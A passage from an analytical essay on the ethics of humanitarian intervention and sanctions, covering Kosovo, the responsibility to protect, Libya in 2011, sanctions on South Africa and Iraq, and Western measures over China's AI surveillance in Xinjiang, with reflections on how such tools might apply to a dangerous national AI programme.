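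The first half of the phrase contradicts a claim that British ministers had made. *Kosovo*, by the barrister Mark Littman, quotes the Foreign Secretary, Robin Cook, as saying in February 1999 that there was clear legal authority for action to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. The commissioners disagreed, and so did Littman. The commissioners' concession left the Charter's rule on force as it was, so other governments could not treat Kosovo as a new legal exception. No court settled the point. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, but the court found that it had no jurisdiction.

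Calling the war "legitimate" implies both that it was morally permissible and that NATO had the standing to wage it. The commissioners' reasons mostly support the first claim. Their appeal to liberation is weaker than it looks, because it justifies the war by a result that nobody could be sure of in March 1999. Like Luban's rule, it would also open a great many governments to attack. The mass expulsions are a better reason, and they fall within Walzer's exception for massacre and similar crimes.

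If breaking the law is accepted as justified in some cases, governments with worse motives can claim the same justification. In 2008 Russia sent its army into Georgia and said it was stopping a genocide in the breakaway region of South Ossetia. An inquiry for the European Union later found no basis for that claim.

Nardin thinks the intervener's character matters less than this suggests. Vietnam did not respect human rights at home, but it was right to drive out the Khmer Rouge, who were slaughtering Cambodians. That seems correct when the killing is plain to see, but it is harder to accept when the danger is a forecast by a government that would gain from being believed, such as one seeking to stop a rival's AI programme.

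### The responsibility to protect

After Kosovo, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked how the world should respond to atrocities such as the Rwandan genocide if intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada set up an international commission, which answered in its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, the report drew on Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng's idea of sovereignty as a responsibility. Under this principle, a state has the first duty to protect its people, and other states have a residual duty if that state cannot or will not do so, or is itself committing the crimes.

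The 2001 commission would have allowed military force only against large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, whether happening or expected. The deaths did not have to be deliberate. They could result from state neglect, or from a natural or environmental catastrophe that the government would not or could not deal with. The commission ruled out force against political repression that stopped short of mass killing or expulsion. An intervention also had to meet four of the traditional conditions for a just war: right intention, last resort, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success. The commission considered the Security Council the best body to authorise force, but suggested turning to the General Assembly or a regional organisation if the Council failed to act.

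The world's governments adopted a much narrower version at a UN summit in 2005, covering only genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They declared themselves "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and a state is manifestly failing to protect its population from those crimes. They left out the commission's tests for using force, its references to neglect and natural catastrophe, and its alternatives to acting through the Council. So the 2005 text would not have made the Kosovo war lawful. It also does not oblige the Council to act, since the United Nations describes it as a political commitment that rests on older legal duties.

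Keeping the list short answers the common objection that a right to stop genocide must lead to a right to stop every lesser abuse. Walzer, whom Nardin quotes, replies that there is "a chasm, with nastiness on one side and genocide on the other". Some cases do fall in between, but a short list makes it harder for a powerful state to use whatever grievance it has to justify war.

### Libya, 2011

In February 2011 Libyans began to protest against Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled for more than forty years. His forces killed more than 100 people in the first few days, and the protests became an armed rebellion. The Security Council imposed sanctions that month and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March Qaddafi's troops had retaken several towns and were advancing on Benghazi, the rebels' main city.

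On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by 10 votes to none, with 5 abstentions. It authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, set up a no-fly zone and excluded any foreign occupation force. The Arab League had asked for the no-fly zone, and China said it did not use its veto because of the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union. The French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told the Council that perhaps only hours were left. Ban Ki-moon, by then Secretary-General, called the decision a "historic" affirmation of the responsibility to protect, according to UN News' *Libya* (2011).

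The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) records why some states abstained. India complained that the Council had very little clear information and had not waited for a report from the Secretary-General's envoy. Russia asked who would enforce the resolution and what the limits would be. Germany warned of a long war with many deaths, and Brazil feared that force would do civilians more harm than good. Supporters replied that the sole aim was to protect civilians, and the American ambassador, Susan Rice, said that Libyans should decide Libya's future.

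The aim soon grew beyond protecting civilians. In April Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire, which the rebels rejected because it left him in office. The rebels took Tripoli in August with the help of NATO bombing. In October they caught and killed Qaddafi after NATO aircraft hit his convoy.

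Lord Richards, who then headed the British armed forces, said in *Oral evidence* to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that the early aims were to evacuate non-combatants and keep Benghazi from falling, not to change the regime. In its report, *Libya* (2016), the committee concluded that a limited operation had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change by the summer of 2011.

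Some of the mission's expansion in Libya was hard to avoid. Hamid (2016) points out in *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They’re wrong* that critics of the wider mission never explain how anyone could have protected civilians while Qaddafi was still waging war on them. If a government is itself the danger, the danger may return as soon as the bombing stops. Nardin notes that even Walzer's original account allows a rescuer to remove the tyrant who ordered the killing, if necessary. But Russia and China had let through a resolution to protect civilians, and NATO never went back to the Security Council for permission to do more.

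### Would there have been a massacre in Benghazi?

Hamid mainly argues that people also die when other countries don't intervene. He says that 1,000 to 2,000 people had already died when the bombing began, and that Qaddafi had called protesters "cockroaches" and promised to cleanse the country house by house. Lord Richards told the committee that officials felt unable to ignore evidence that a massacre was more than likely. The analyst H.A. Hellyer wrote in *The imperfect nature of the UK’s Libya report* (The National) that Libyans on both sides would have been baffled to hear that the threat was overstated.

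The committee found that the available evidence did not support the claim that Qaddafi would have ordered a massacre of Benghazi's civilians. Benjamin Friedman of the Cato Institute, an American think tank opposed to most military intervention, argues that Qaddafi's troops committed some war crimes in the rebel towns they retook but did not slaughter the inhabitants when they had the chance. The political scientist Alan Kuperman used figures from Misrata, where the fighting was heavy. Of 949 people wounded there in the first seven weeks, about 3 per cent were women or children, which suggests that the troops were mostly not firing at random, though some of the wounded men may also have been civilians.

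Qaddafi would most likely have killed or jailed many rebels and suspected supporters, without trying to kill the city's population at large. Governments had decent grounds to fear worse, but their evidence was weaker than they implied in their speeches. Alison Pargeter, a specialist on Libya, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that events were so chaotic that it was hard to establish what was happening.

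The two sides also disagree about how the war would have gone without the intervention. Kuperman thinks that Qaddafi would have won within weeks and that the intervention multiplied the number of deaths several times. Hamid thinks that neither side could have won. He puts the death toll of the seven-month NATO operation at about 8,000, apparently most of them combatants, and cites a Human Rights Watch finding that the air strikes killed at least 72 civilians. He compares Libya with Syria, where nobody stopped the government and more than 400,000 people had died by 2016. The comparison is loose because Syria has more than three times as many people and foreign powers armed both sides there.

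### The aftermath

A second civil war began in Libya in May 2014 and killed about 4,500 people in its first 22 months. The country split between rival governments, and the extremist group ISIS seized territory. The International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, says that the United States and its partners put Libya on the path to this war by helping to topple Qaddafi. Hamid replies that the second war started two and a half years after NATO left, and he blames foreign governments for doing so little to help in between. The Conversation's *Libya’s collapse into chaos is not an argument against intervention* similarly separates whether it was right to intervene from how well the intervention was carried out.

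Hamid adds that later events cannot make a just decision unjust. That is true of events nobody could foresee, but he also writes that serious instability was bound to follow Qaddafi's fall because Qaddafi had spent four decades preventing any independent institutions from forming. If so, governments could have foreseen the instability in March 2011, and the condition of a reasonable prospect of success required them to plan for it.

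The war also made the Security Council less willing to authorise force. Charles Kupchan of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told the news agency IPS that Russia and China felt deceived when a mission to protect civilians became one of regime change, and that this shaped their position on Syria (Common Dreams, 2013). In October 2011 they vetoed a resolution that condemned Syria's repression but did not authorise force. Russia's delegate cited Libya, though Russia also had an ally and a naval base in Syria to protect. South Africa, which had voted for Resolution 1973, abstained. Brazil proposed that the Council monitor how states carry out any future mandate to use force. Since Libya, the Council has not authorised force against a functioning government to protect that government's own people.

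Governments that feared being next drew another lesson from Libya. Qaddafi had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The IPS article reports that North Korea saw his fate as proof that it had been right to build the bomb, and that hard-liners in Iran were citing it too. A government that expects advanced AI to protect it from invasion could reason the same way and refuse to give up its programme, however dangerous others think it is.

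### Could an AI programme meet the threshold?

An AI programme could meet the 2005 threshold if a government used it to commit one of the four crimes. The definitions do not depend on the tool, so a state that used AI to pick out members of a minority for killing or mass deportation would commit the same crime as one that used paper lists. Surveillance alone would not qualify, but it could form part of a crime against humanity if it served the mass imprisonment or persecution of a civilian population. Critics accuse China of this in its treatment of the Uyghurs. Even then, other states would need the Security Council's agreement to use force lawfully.

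Reckless AI development does not fit any of the four crimes. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and crimes against humanity require an attack directed at civilians. A government that lets a laboratory train a system it may be unable to control is not attacking anyone, and even if the system went on to kill a million people, the deaths would not amount to one of these crimes. The 2001 version comes closer to covering such a case, because it included neglect and deaths that had not yet happened, but it called for clear evidence of what was coming. Experts still disagree about what the army approaching a city in Libya would have done there, even though governments could watch it advance. Forecasts about an untested AI system are much less certain.

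Governments have also resisted extending the doctrine. In May 2008 a cyclone killed well over 100,000 people in Burma, and the ruling generals held up foreign aid. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested invoking the responsibility to protect to deliver aid without the generals' consent, but China and others refused. *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, a 2009 report by UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, opposed applying the doctrine to disease, climate change or natural disasters, arguing that this would undermine the 2005 agreement.

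Very little published work extends the doctrine to catastrophic risk, and apparently none develops a proposal for AI. The political theorist Robyn Eckersley made one of the closest arguments in 2007, about the environment. She thought the best case for "ecological intervention" was a collective response to an emergency that spreads across borders and threatens public safety in the region. McKinnon (2020), in *Endangering humanity*, proposes a new international crime of "postericide", for wrongfully creating a danger of near extinction. It would cover reckless as well as intentional conduct, so it might apply to the head of an AI laboratory or the minister who licensed one. It would allow such people to be tried, but would not permit a military attack on the laboratory. States could adopt the crime and then add it to the four in the 2005 text, but McKinnon's proposal does not depend on their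 doing so.

When an AI programme endangers people abroad, other governments can go to the Security Council without invoking the responsibility to protect, because the Council can already act against a threat to the peace. The gap in the doctrine matters more when a reckless programme endangers only its own country's people. Governments have agreed on no rule that would permit force in that case, so any outside pressure would have to come from milder measures, such as sanctions.

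## South Africa and Iraq: who asked for sanctions and who suffered from them

Sanctions against South Africa and Iraq put pressure on brutal governments, but also hurt people who had no say in those governments' policies. The largest movement of black South Africans had asked for sanctions, whereas Iraqis had no free press or organisation through which to support or oppose them. The main measures against South Africa also restricted only parts of its trade, while the embargo on Iraq cut off nearly all of Iraq's trade.

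### The call for sanctions on South Africa

Under apartheid, a white minority ruled South Africa through laws that segregated people by race and denied the black majority a vote in national elections. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, called for sanctions in 1959. In an appeal to the British public, Luthuli, Naicker and Brown, who led the ANC, the South African Indian Congress and the Liberal Party respectively, wrote that the alternative was "a bleak prospect of unending discrimination". Luthuli acknowledged that a boycott would cause Africans hardship, but said they were willing to endure this if the boycott shortened the struggle. The government banned the ANC in 1960. In December 1987 its exiled president, Oliver Tambo, was still asking for stiffer sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ANC Chief Calls On Nations to Pressure Pretoria With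 Stiffer Sanctions*.

The UN Security Council recommended an arms embargo against South Africa in 1963 and made it compulsory in 1977, a year after police shot schoolchildren protesting in Soweto. In Resolution 418 (1977) the Council declared that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat to international peace, "having regard to" its government's policies. South Africa did threaten other countries, having invaded Angola in 1975, but the wording also let governments act against apartheid without claiming that repression alone gave them the right. South Africa responded by building up its own arms industry.

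In October 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Ronald Reagan's veto. The act banned new American investment in South Africa, loans to its government, and imports of its coal, uranium, textiles, iron, steel and farm products. It also banned the sale of computers to the army, the police, the prisons and the agencies that controlled black people's movements. Other government offices could buy computers only if somebody verified what they were used for. The act still allowed investment in firms owned by black South Africans, and loans to the government for housing, education and humanitarian projects open to everyone.

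Congress wanted South Africa to become a nonracial democracy. Walzer could accept this constitutional aim only because he counted apartheid among his exceptions, but supporters of the human-rights standard can accept it without making an exception.

The act listed five conditions for ending the sanctions:

- releasing Nelson Mandela and other political prisoners
- ending the state of emergency
- legalising political parties
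- repealing two of the main apartheid laws
- agreeing to negotiate with representatives of the black majority

President George H. W. Bush declared in July 1991 that South Africa had met the conditions for lifting US sanctions. The ANC thought this was premature and did not ask the world to end sanctions until September 1993. A population can ask foreigners for sanctions and still have no control over when they end.

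### Whether black workers agreed

Reagan had objected that sanctions would first hurt black workers, who already suffered most from apartheid. In his veto message, published by the Reagan Library (1986), he wrote that the ban on sugar imports threatened the livelihoods of 23,000 black farmers, and that more than half a million black workers depended on mining. Up to 1.5 million foreigners worked in South Africa and sent money to families in poorer countries nearby. A year later, he reported rising unemployment among black sugar and coal workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Doubts Sanction Effect on South Africa*.

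Black opinion shifted quickly, and survey results depended heavily on the question. The Black Sash (1985), the magazine of a South African anti-apartheid group, printed a survey of black workers that February. In it, 26 per cent supported trade sanctions and 74 per cent thought them bad. By September, after months of unrest, a Gallup poll found that 77 per cent of urban black people supported sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Blacks Give U.S. Firms Low Mark on Apartheid* (1985) reported that nearly half of those polled expected to suffer from them.

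A 1987 survey is more informative because it covered rural areas and asked people what they would give up. The Mail & Guardian's *Blacks do back sanctions, warns survey* (1987) reports that, of 800 black respondents, 46 per cent wanted sanctions until the government met demands such as freeing prisoners, 21 per cent wanted them until it surrendered power, and 26 per cent opposed them. But 60 per cent would not accept any black job losses, 26 per cent would accept some, and only 14 per cent supported sanctions whatever the consequences.

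The sociologist Lawrence Schlemmer objected that the survey named the politicians behind each position, so that opposing sanctions meant siding with the government. Respondents were also under pressure to oppose sanctions, because emergency rules made in 1986 treated public calls for them as subversive. Most black South Africans probably wanted foreign economic pressure, but did not agree to lose their livelihoods for it. The ANC had a good claim to speak for them, and won about 63 per cent of the vote in the first free election, in 1994. But a movement's request for sanctions does not settle how much hardship an individual miner should have to bear.

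### What sanctions contributed to the end of apartheid

South Africa's government legalised the ANC and released Mandela in February 1990. The economist Philip Levy doubts that sanctions contributed much to these changes. In *Sanctions on South Africa* (Levy, 1999), he argues that their economic impact was limited and that the political change came long after governments had imposed them. He credits other causes, including the collapse of the communist bloc, which had made white South Africans less afraid of an ANC government. He thinks the main effect of sanctions was probably psychological.

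*Policy change and economic growth*, a South African policy paper, describes the decade before 1994 as the country's worst for growth since the Second World War. It lists sanctions among the causes, along with political instability and bad economic policy. Foreign banks did some of the damage when they began refusing to renew loans in 1985. They were reacting to unrest and the risk of not being repaid as much as to any government's policy.

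In an essay on South African History Online, a campaigner who had worked for sanctions since 1966 admits that they were neither swift nor overwhelmingly effective, but still thinks they played an important part. That seems fair. Sanctions made apartheid harder to maintain when strikes and protests were already making it unworkable, and an organised movement inside the country could turn foreign pressure into negotiations.

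### The embargo on Iraq

The Security Council imposed a near-total embargo on Iraq in August 1990, days after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait. An American-led coalition drove the army out early in 1991. The Council then said it would keep the embargo until Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles under international inspection.

The Council allowed food and medicine in, but Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food and could no longer sell the oil that paid for it. The government began rationing food almost immediately. Coalition bombing also wrecked power stations, water supplies and sewage works.

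In 1995 the Council offered the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The UN controlled the money. Saddam's government negotiated slowly, and the first food did not arrive until March 1997. The UN ran the programme in the Kurdish north, which had broken away from Saddam's control, while the Iraqi government distributed the goods elsewhere. An independent inquiry later found that the government had collected about 1.8 billion dollars in kickbacks and illegal surcharges.

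Iraq's government also had reason to doubt that disarming would end the embargo. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, publicly disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, and President Bill Clinton suggested the sanctions would last as long as Saddam stayed in power. A government has little reason to comply if it expects the punishment to continue anyway. The American act on South Africa was better in this respect, because it listed the conditions for lifting sanctions and Washington kept to them.

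### The figure of 500,000 children

In 1995 two researchers estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 children in Iraq. They based the figure on a small survey in Baghdad, run for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization with Iraqi government staff. The next year a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the UN, about half a million dead children. She replied that "the price is worth it", an answer she later regretted. When researchers returned to the same families in 1996 and 1997, they could not confirm many of the deaths, some of which had been miscarriages or stillbirths.

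In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran a much larger survey. It covered about 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq, where the government supplied the interviewers, and 14,000 in the Kurdish north. In the centre and south, the number of children dying before the age of five had apparently risen from 56 per thousand births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died from 1991 to 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. That estimate uses a projected decline as its baseline, not the actual death rate of the 1980s, and it includes the effects of the war as well as the embargo.

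*Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) explains why the 1999 survey was wrong. After the 2003 invasion, three large surveys asked Iraqi women about all their births, and none showed a huge rise in child deaths after 1990. All three put the child death rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per thousand. The organisers of the first, in 2004, were so sure that mothers were leaving out deaths that they interviewed every household again, but the rate was still low. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 data to get sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when officials entered the answers into computers.

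The Geneva International Centre for Justice rejects their conclusion in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. People do forget or conceal some deaths in any such survey, but three different surveys are unlikely to have missed most deaths to the same extent. The UN revised its own estimates in 2009. Both sides in the argument over the 2003 invasion used the false figures. Opponents cited them to warn what war would do to a weakened population, and in 2010 the former British prime minister Tony Blair defended the war by contrasting a rate of 130 before the invasion with 40 after it.

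### The harm that remains well supported

The embargo still did serious harm. Food, clean water, medicine and health care were in short supply in the 1990s. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, a study of Iraqi survey data, reports higher rates of malnutrition among young children and cites a health ministry analysis that put the fall in health funding at 90 per cent. The later surveys also suggest a slight rise in child deaths between 1990 and 1991.

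It is hard to say how much of this the embargo caused. Bombing had destroyed the waterworks, Saddam had bankrupted the country in an eight-year war with Iran, and his government delayed the oil-for-food programme. Dyson and Cetorelli consider the sanctions a very small part of the troubles he brought on Iraq. Their judgement may be too generous to the governments that maintained the embargo, since they could see that Saddam would protect his army and supporters first. Food rationing probably prevented many deaths, but people can survive on rations and still be much poorer, sicker and more dependent on the government that hands them out.

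### The weapons programmes

Sanctions probably helped to disarm Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had not restarted the programme. Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons capability after sanctions ended. The governments that invaded had wrongly believed he still had the weapons.

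The embargo was one of several causes. Bombing destroyed some facilities, and UN inspectors found and dismantled many more before they left in 1998. But sanctions gave Saddam a reason to admit the inspectors and deprived him of money and foreign parts. The Survey Group also found that his government revived its military purchases once the oil-for-food programme began to bring in money. This makes it hard to separate the useful part of an embargo from the cruel part, because the same oil revenue could pay for flour or missile components. Still, arms controls and inspections did not require Iraqi children to go hungry, and closer monitoring of the money might have achieved as much with less suffering.

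### How often sanctions succeed

The standard estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who studied cases since the First World War. They scored each case from one to four on how far the target did what was wanted, and again on how much sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. By this method, 40 of the 115 cases in the 1990 edition of their study succeeded, and the rate in the larger 2007 edition was again about 34 per cent. In the 2007 edition, sanctions succeeded about half the time when the goal was a modest change of policy, and about 30 per cent of the time when the goal was to change the regime.

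The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18, the target had not made the demanded concession in eight, and six were ordinary trade disputes. He could not tell whether sanctions had worked in the remaining three. That brings the success rate below 5 per cent.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Pape wanted sanctions to be the best explanation for a concession, whereas Hufbauer and his colleagues accepted a substantial contribution alongside other causes. Pape's test may be too strict, because sanctions can matter without being decisive, as they did in South Africa. Both counts of successful sanctions depend on judgements about why governments changed course, and both probably leave out threats that worked without being carried out. They are also weak evidence of how a government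 would respond to sanctions over a technology it thought vital to its survival. Giving up that technology would be more than a modest change of policy, so the chance of success would probably be less than half, even on the more favourable count.

Sanctions can also give a government a reason to repress its opponents, which weakens the people most likely to change its policy, according to *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions*, an essay in *Ethics and International Affairs*.

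### How many people sanctions kill

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, The Lancet Global Health, 2025) compares death rates before, during and after sanctions, using data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. Among countries without sanctions, it gives more weight to those that resembled sanctioned countries. It estimates that sanctions raised death rates by about 9 per cent among children under five and about 2 per cent among people aged 60 to 80. The effect generally grew the longer the sanctions lasted.

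By one estimate, sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677), more than five times the number of battle deaths. American sanctions accounted for most of the effect. UN sanctions had no statistically significant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that UN sanctions were harmless. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a 2024 review, links them to a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy.

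The total is much less certain than the general finding that sanctions kill people. Western governments often sanction countries that are already sliding into economic collapse or civil war, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the crisis from those of the sanctions. Rodríguez and his colleagues tested for this in several ways and found no significant difference in death rates just before sanctions began, but such tests cannot rule out every hidden cause. In many poor countries, death rates are estimated from surveys, which can be badly misleading, as one was in Iraq. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank that opposes many American sanctions, funded the research. Earlier evidence was thinner. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a 2023 systematic review, found 31 core studies, only one of which used a method designed to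 imitate an experiment.

### Sanctions as siege

The philosopher Joy Gordon argues that sanctions are a modern form of siege. In *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"*, written while the embargo on Iraq was in force, she holds that both are intended to harm civilians, which the traditional rules of war forbid. A pilot who bombs an arms factory may wish that nobody lived nearby, because the raid would work just as well. But an embargo meant to make people desperate enough to turn on their rulers fails unless those people suffer. In *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), Gordon adds that sanctions do the most harm to the weakest and least political people.

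The comparison with a siege fits Iraq fairly well but South Africa rather badly. The 1986 act left South Africans free to trade with most of the world, and some South Africans had asked for sanctions, which people under siege do not do. *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a reply to Gordon, argues that sanctions have gone wrong because governments designed and ran them badly, and that this does not make all sanctions unethical. Gordon can answer that governments keep designing them badly, and that people who have already suffered are not compensated when later sanctions are designed better.

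Pattison (2015), in *The Morality of Sanctions*, defends sanctions against the charges that they are indiscriminate, intend harm and use the suffering of innocent people as a means. An embargo that causes hardship may still be better than going to war or letting a massacre continue, but this only counts in its favour if those really are the alternatives. During much of the 1990s, governments could instead have kept the arms controls on Iraq and lifted most of the other sanctions.

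In *Economic statecraft* (2018), Cécile Fabre argues that nobody has a right to trade that outweighs the basic rights of others, so governments may use sanctions to stop serious human rights violations, subject to conditions such as proportionality. People who take part in the violations make themselves liable to some harm. This supports freezing a general's bank account or refusing to sell him weapons, but gives much less support to impoverishing his conscripts' parents, who can object that their own rights count too.

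Sanctions are easiest to defend when they directly restrict the wrongdoing. An arms embargo, for example, can succeed by leaving the army short of arms, without civilians having to suffer. The 2024 paper *Economic sanctions and just war theory* similarly argues that penalties on particular individuals, and on goods used to violate human rights, can pass the tests of proportionality and discrimination, while comprehensive sanctions and penalties on whole sectors such as oil cannot. It also concedes that there is too little evidence to say whether these narrow measures work.

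Consent matters to Gordon's argument because people who accept hardship for their own liberation are not simply being used. But although a majority can ask for sanctions on behalf of a movement, it cannot easily give up food on behalf of a family that disagrees. Majority support may be enough to justify sanctions if the harm is moderate and the people who bear it also stand to gain, but probably not if many people would die.

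### Broad sanctions over an AI programme

Most citizens of a country with a dangerous AI programme would be in the Iraqis' position, even in a democracy. They did not choose the programme, may know little about it and cannot shut it down. No movement like the ANC has an obvious claim to speak for them about AI. If the danger is to the country's own people, outsiders who say they are protecting them should at least find out whether they want sanctions. The South African surveys show that the question has to mention the hardship sanctions would cause.

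When a programme endangers people in other countries, they do not need the local population's permission to protect themselves, but they still have to justify harming people who are not responsible for it. It makes little difference that the programme might kill the local population too. They could reasonably accept some hardship to avoid that, but this does not mean they have agreed to lose their jobs or their medicine.

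A broad embargo would also be a poor way to affect the programme. A government that thought AI vital to its security would supply its computing centres with electricity and money before its hospitals. For the embargo to work, citizens would have to suffer enough to demand a change and be free enough to make their government listen. That could take years, while a laboratory might finish training a dangerous system in months.

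An embargo may also kill more people than it saves. Rodríguez and his colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions cause about two extra deaths a year for every 10,000 people, which would mean 10,000 deaths a year in a country of 50 million. Suppose the expected toll of that country's AI programme is also 10,000, as in the earlier example of a raid. An embargo with a one-in-three chance of stopping the programme would prevent about 3,300 deaths on average, and it would cause that many in four months. If the programme's expected toll were much higher, the embargo would prevent more deaths than it caused. But the estimated death rate is an average that includes many mild sanctions, and a near-total embargo could be far deadlier.

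Refusing to sell equipment to the programme, or penalising the people who run it, avoids most of this harm and does not rely on making the public desperate. An early example is the 1986 act, which banned computer sales to the agencies that enforced apartheid and required checks on sales to the rest of the government. Such measures can still put ordinary workers out of work, and a determined government may find other suppliers or make the goods itself, as South Africa did with weapons.

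## Xinjiang: sanctions over AI surveillance of a state's own people

Foreign governments have already tried such narrow measures over China's AI surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. About 11.6 million Uyghurs live in Xinjiang, a large region in north-west China. From late 2016 the Chinese government detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims there, mostly without trial, in what it called vocational training centres. Software helped officials choose whom to detain. Nearly all the harm fell on people inside China, so this is the clearest case so far of foreign pressure over an AI programme that endangers a state's own people.

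### How the platform flagged people

The software is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system supplied by a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), for which a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The researchers never logged in or saw the central system, so they could establish what information the app collects but not how the platform processes it.

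The data comes from checkpoints, street cameras (some with face recognition) and devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also uses electricity, petrol station and parcel records. Officials visiting homes add details such as height, blood type and religious practice. The platform links all of this to the person's national identity number. In a separate programme, the authorities collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

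The platform sends officers "investigative missions" about people it flags. The app lists 36 types of person for special attention, including those who went to Mecca without permission, stopped using a smartphone, seldom use their front door or enthusiastically collected money for a mosque. It also treats 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Much of this seems to work by simple rules, such as telling police to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. Chinese officials have boasted of precise prediction, but Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system went beyond such rules. There is much stronger evidence that AI was used in Xinjiang to recognise faces than to predict crimes.

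### What officials did with the flags

A flag was a reason to investigate someone, and officials then decided, without a court, whether to detain the person. A leaked police bulletin suggests that they usually detained the people the software flagged. ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and that officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and formally arrested 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not act against 5,508 for the time being. Officials therefore detained about 87 per cent of the people they could act against.

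China's government says the leaked documents are fabricated. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang, judged several such leaks highly likely to be authentic but did not base any finding on them alone.

Human Rights Watch's *China big data program targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a second leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture that includes reasons for individual detentions. Officials detained one woman because the platform had flagged four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. They cited terrorism or extremism for about a tenth of the people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of violence.

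An official who had worked with the system told Human Rights Watch that local arrest quotas led officers to pick people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accuse them of extremism. Later, exhausted officers asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. The government could probably have filled the camps without the platform, since officers could meet the quotas without it. The platform gave officials far more names than informers could have supplied, and a technical-looking reason for each. But it did not save much labour. The authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit homes from 2014, and in late 2017 more than a million to stay with families, so Xinjiang is not yet an example of a government that can control a hostile population with few staff.

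### Export controls, sanctions on officials and import bans

Human Rights Watch called in May 2019 for export controls and for sanctions on the officials responsible. That October the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese bodies to its Entity List, a list of foreign buyers that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers twenty police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The bureau presumes it will refuse licences for most goods, software and technology, but considers some items, such as medical products, case by case. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the aim was to stop American technology from being used to "repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free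 Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

On 22 March 2021 the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada imposed travel bans and asset freezes on four Xinjiang officials and froze the assets of one police body. One of the officials, Zhu Hailun, had approved a secret manual for running the camps, which ICIJ published. The United States sanctioned two of the four the same day. It had already sanctioned other officials in 2020, including Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party secretary who ran the region, but the EU, the UK and Canada left him off their lists.

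The third measure is the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, an American law of December 2021. It presumes that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on the act's list, were made with forced labour, and bars their import unless the importer can prove otherwise. The surveillance is connected to forced labour because officials in Turpan used the platform to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion.

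Western governments were still using all three measures in 2026. In October, ChinaTechNews' *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026) described sanctions as still restricting Hikvision's access to foreign markets. The European Union must renew its penalties on officials every year and has repeatedly done so. Gökmen (2026) reports in *US adds 43 Chinese companies to forced labor import blacklist* that the July additions brought the US import blacklist to 187 companies and were the first under the Trump administration. The European Union has also adopted a ban on goods made with forced labour anywhere in the world, which will apply from December 2027.

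### China's case and its counter-sanctions

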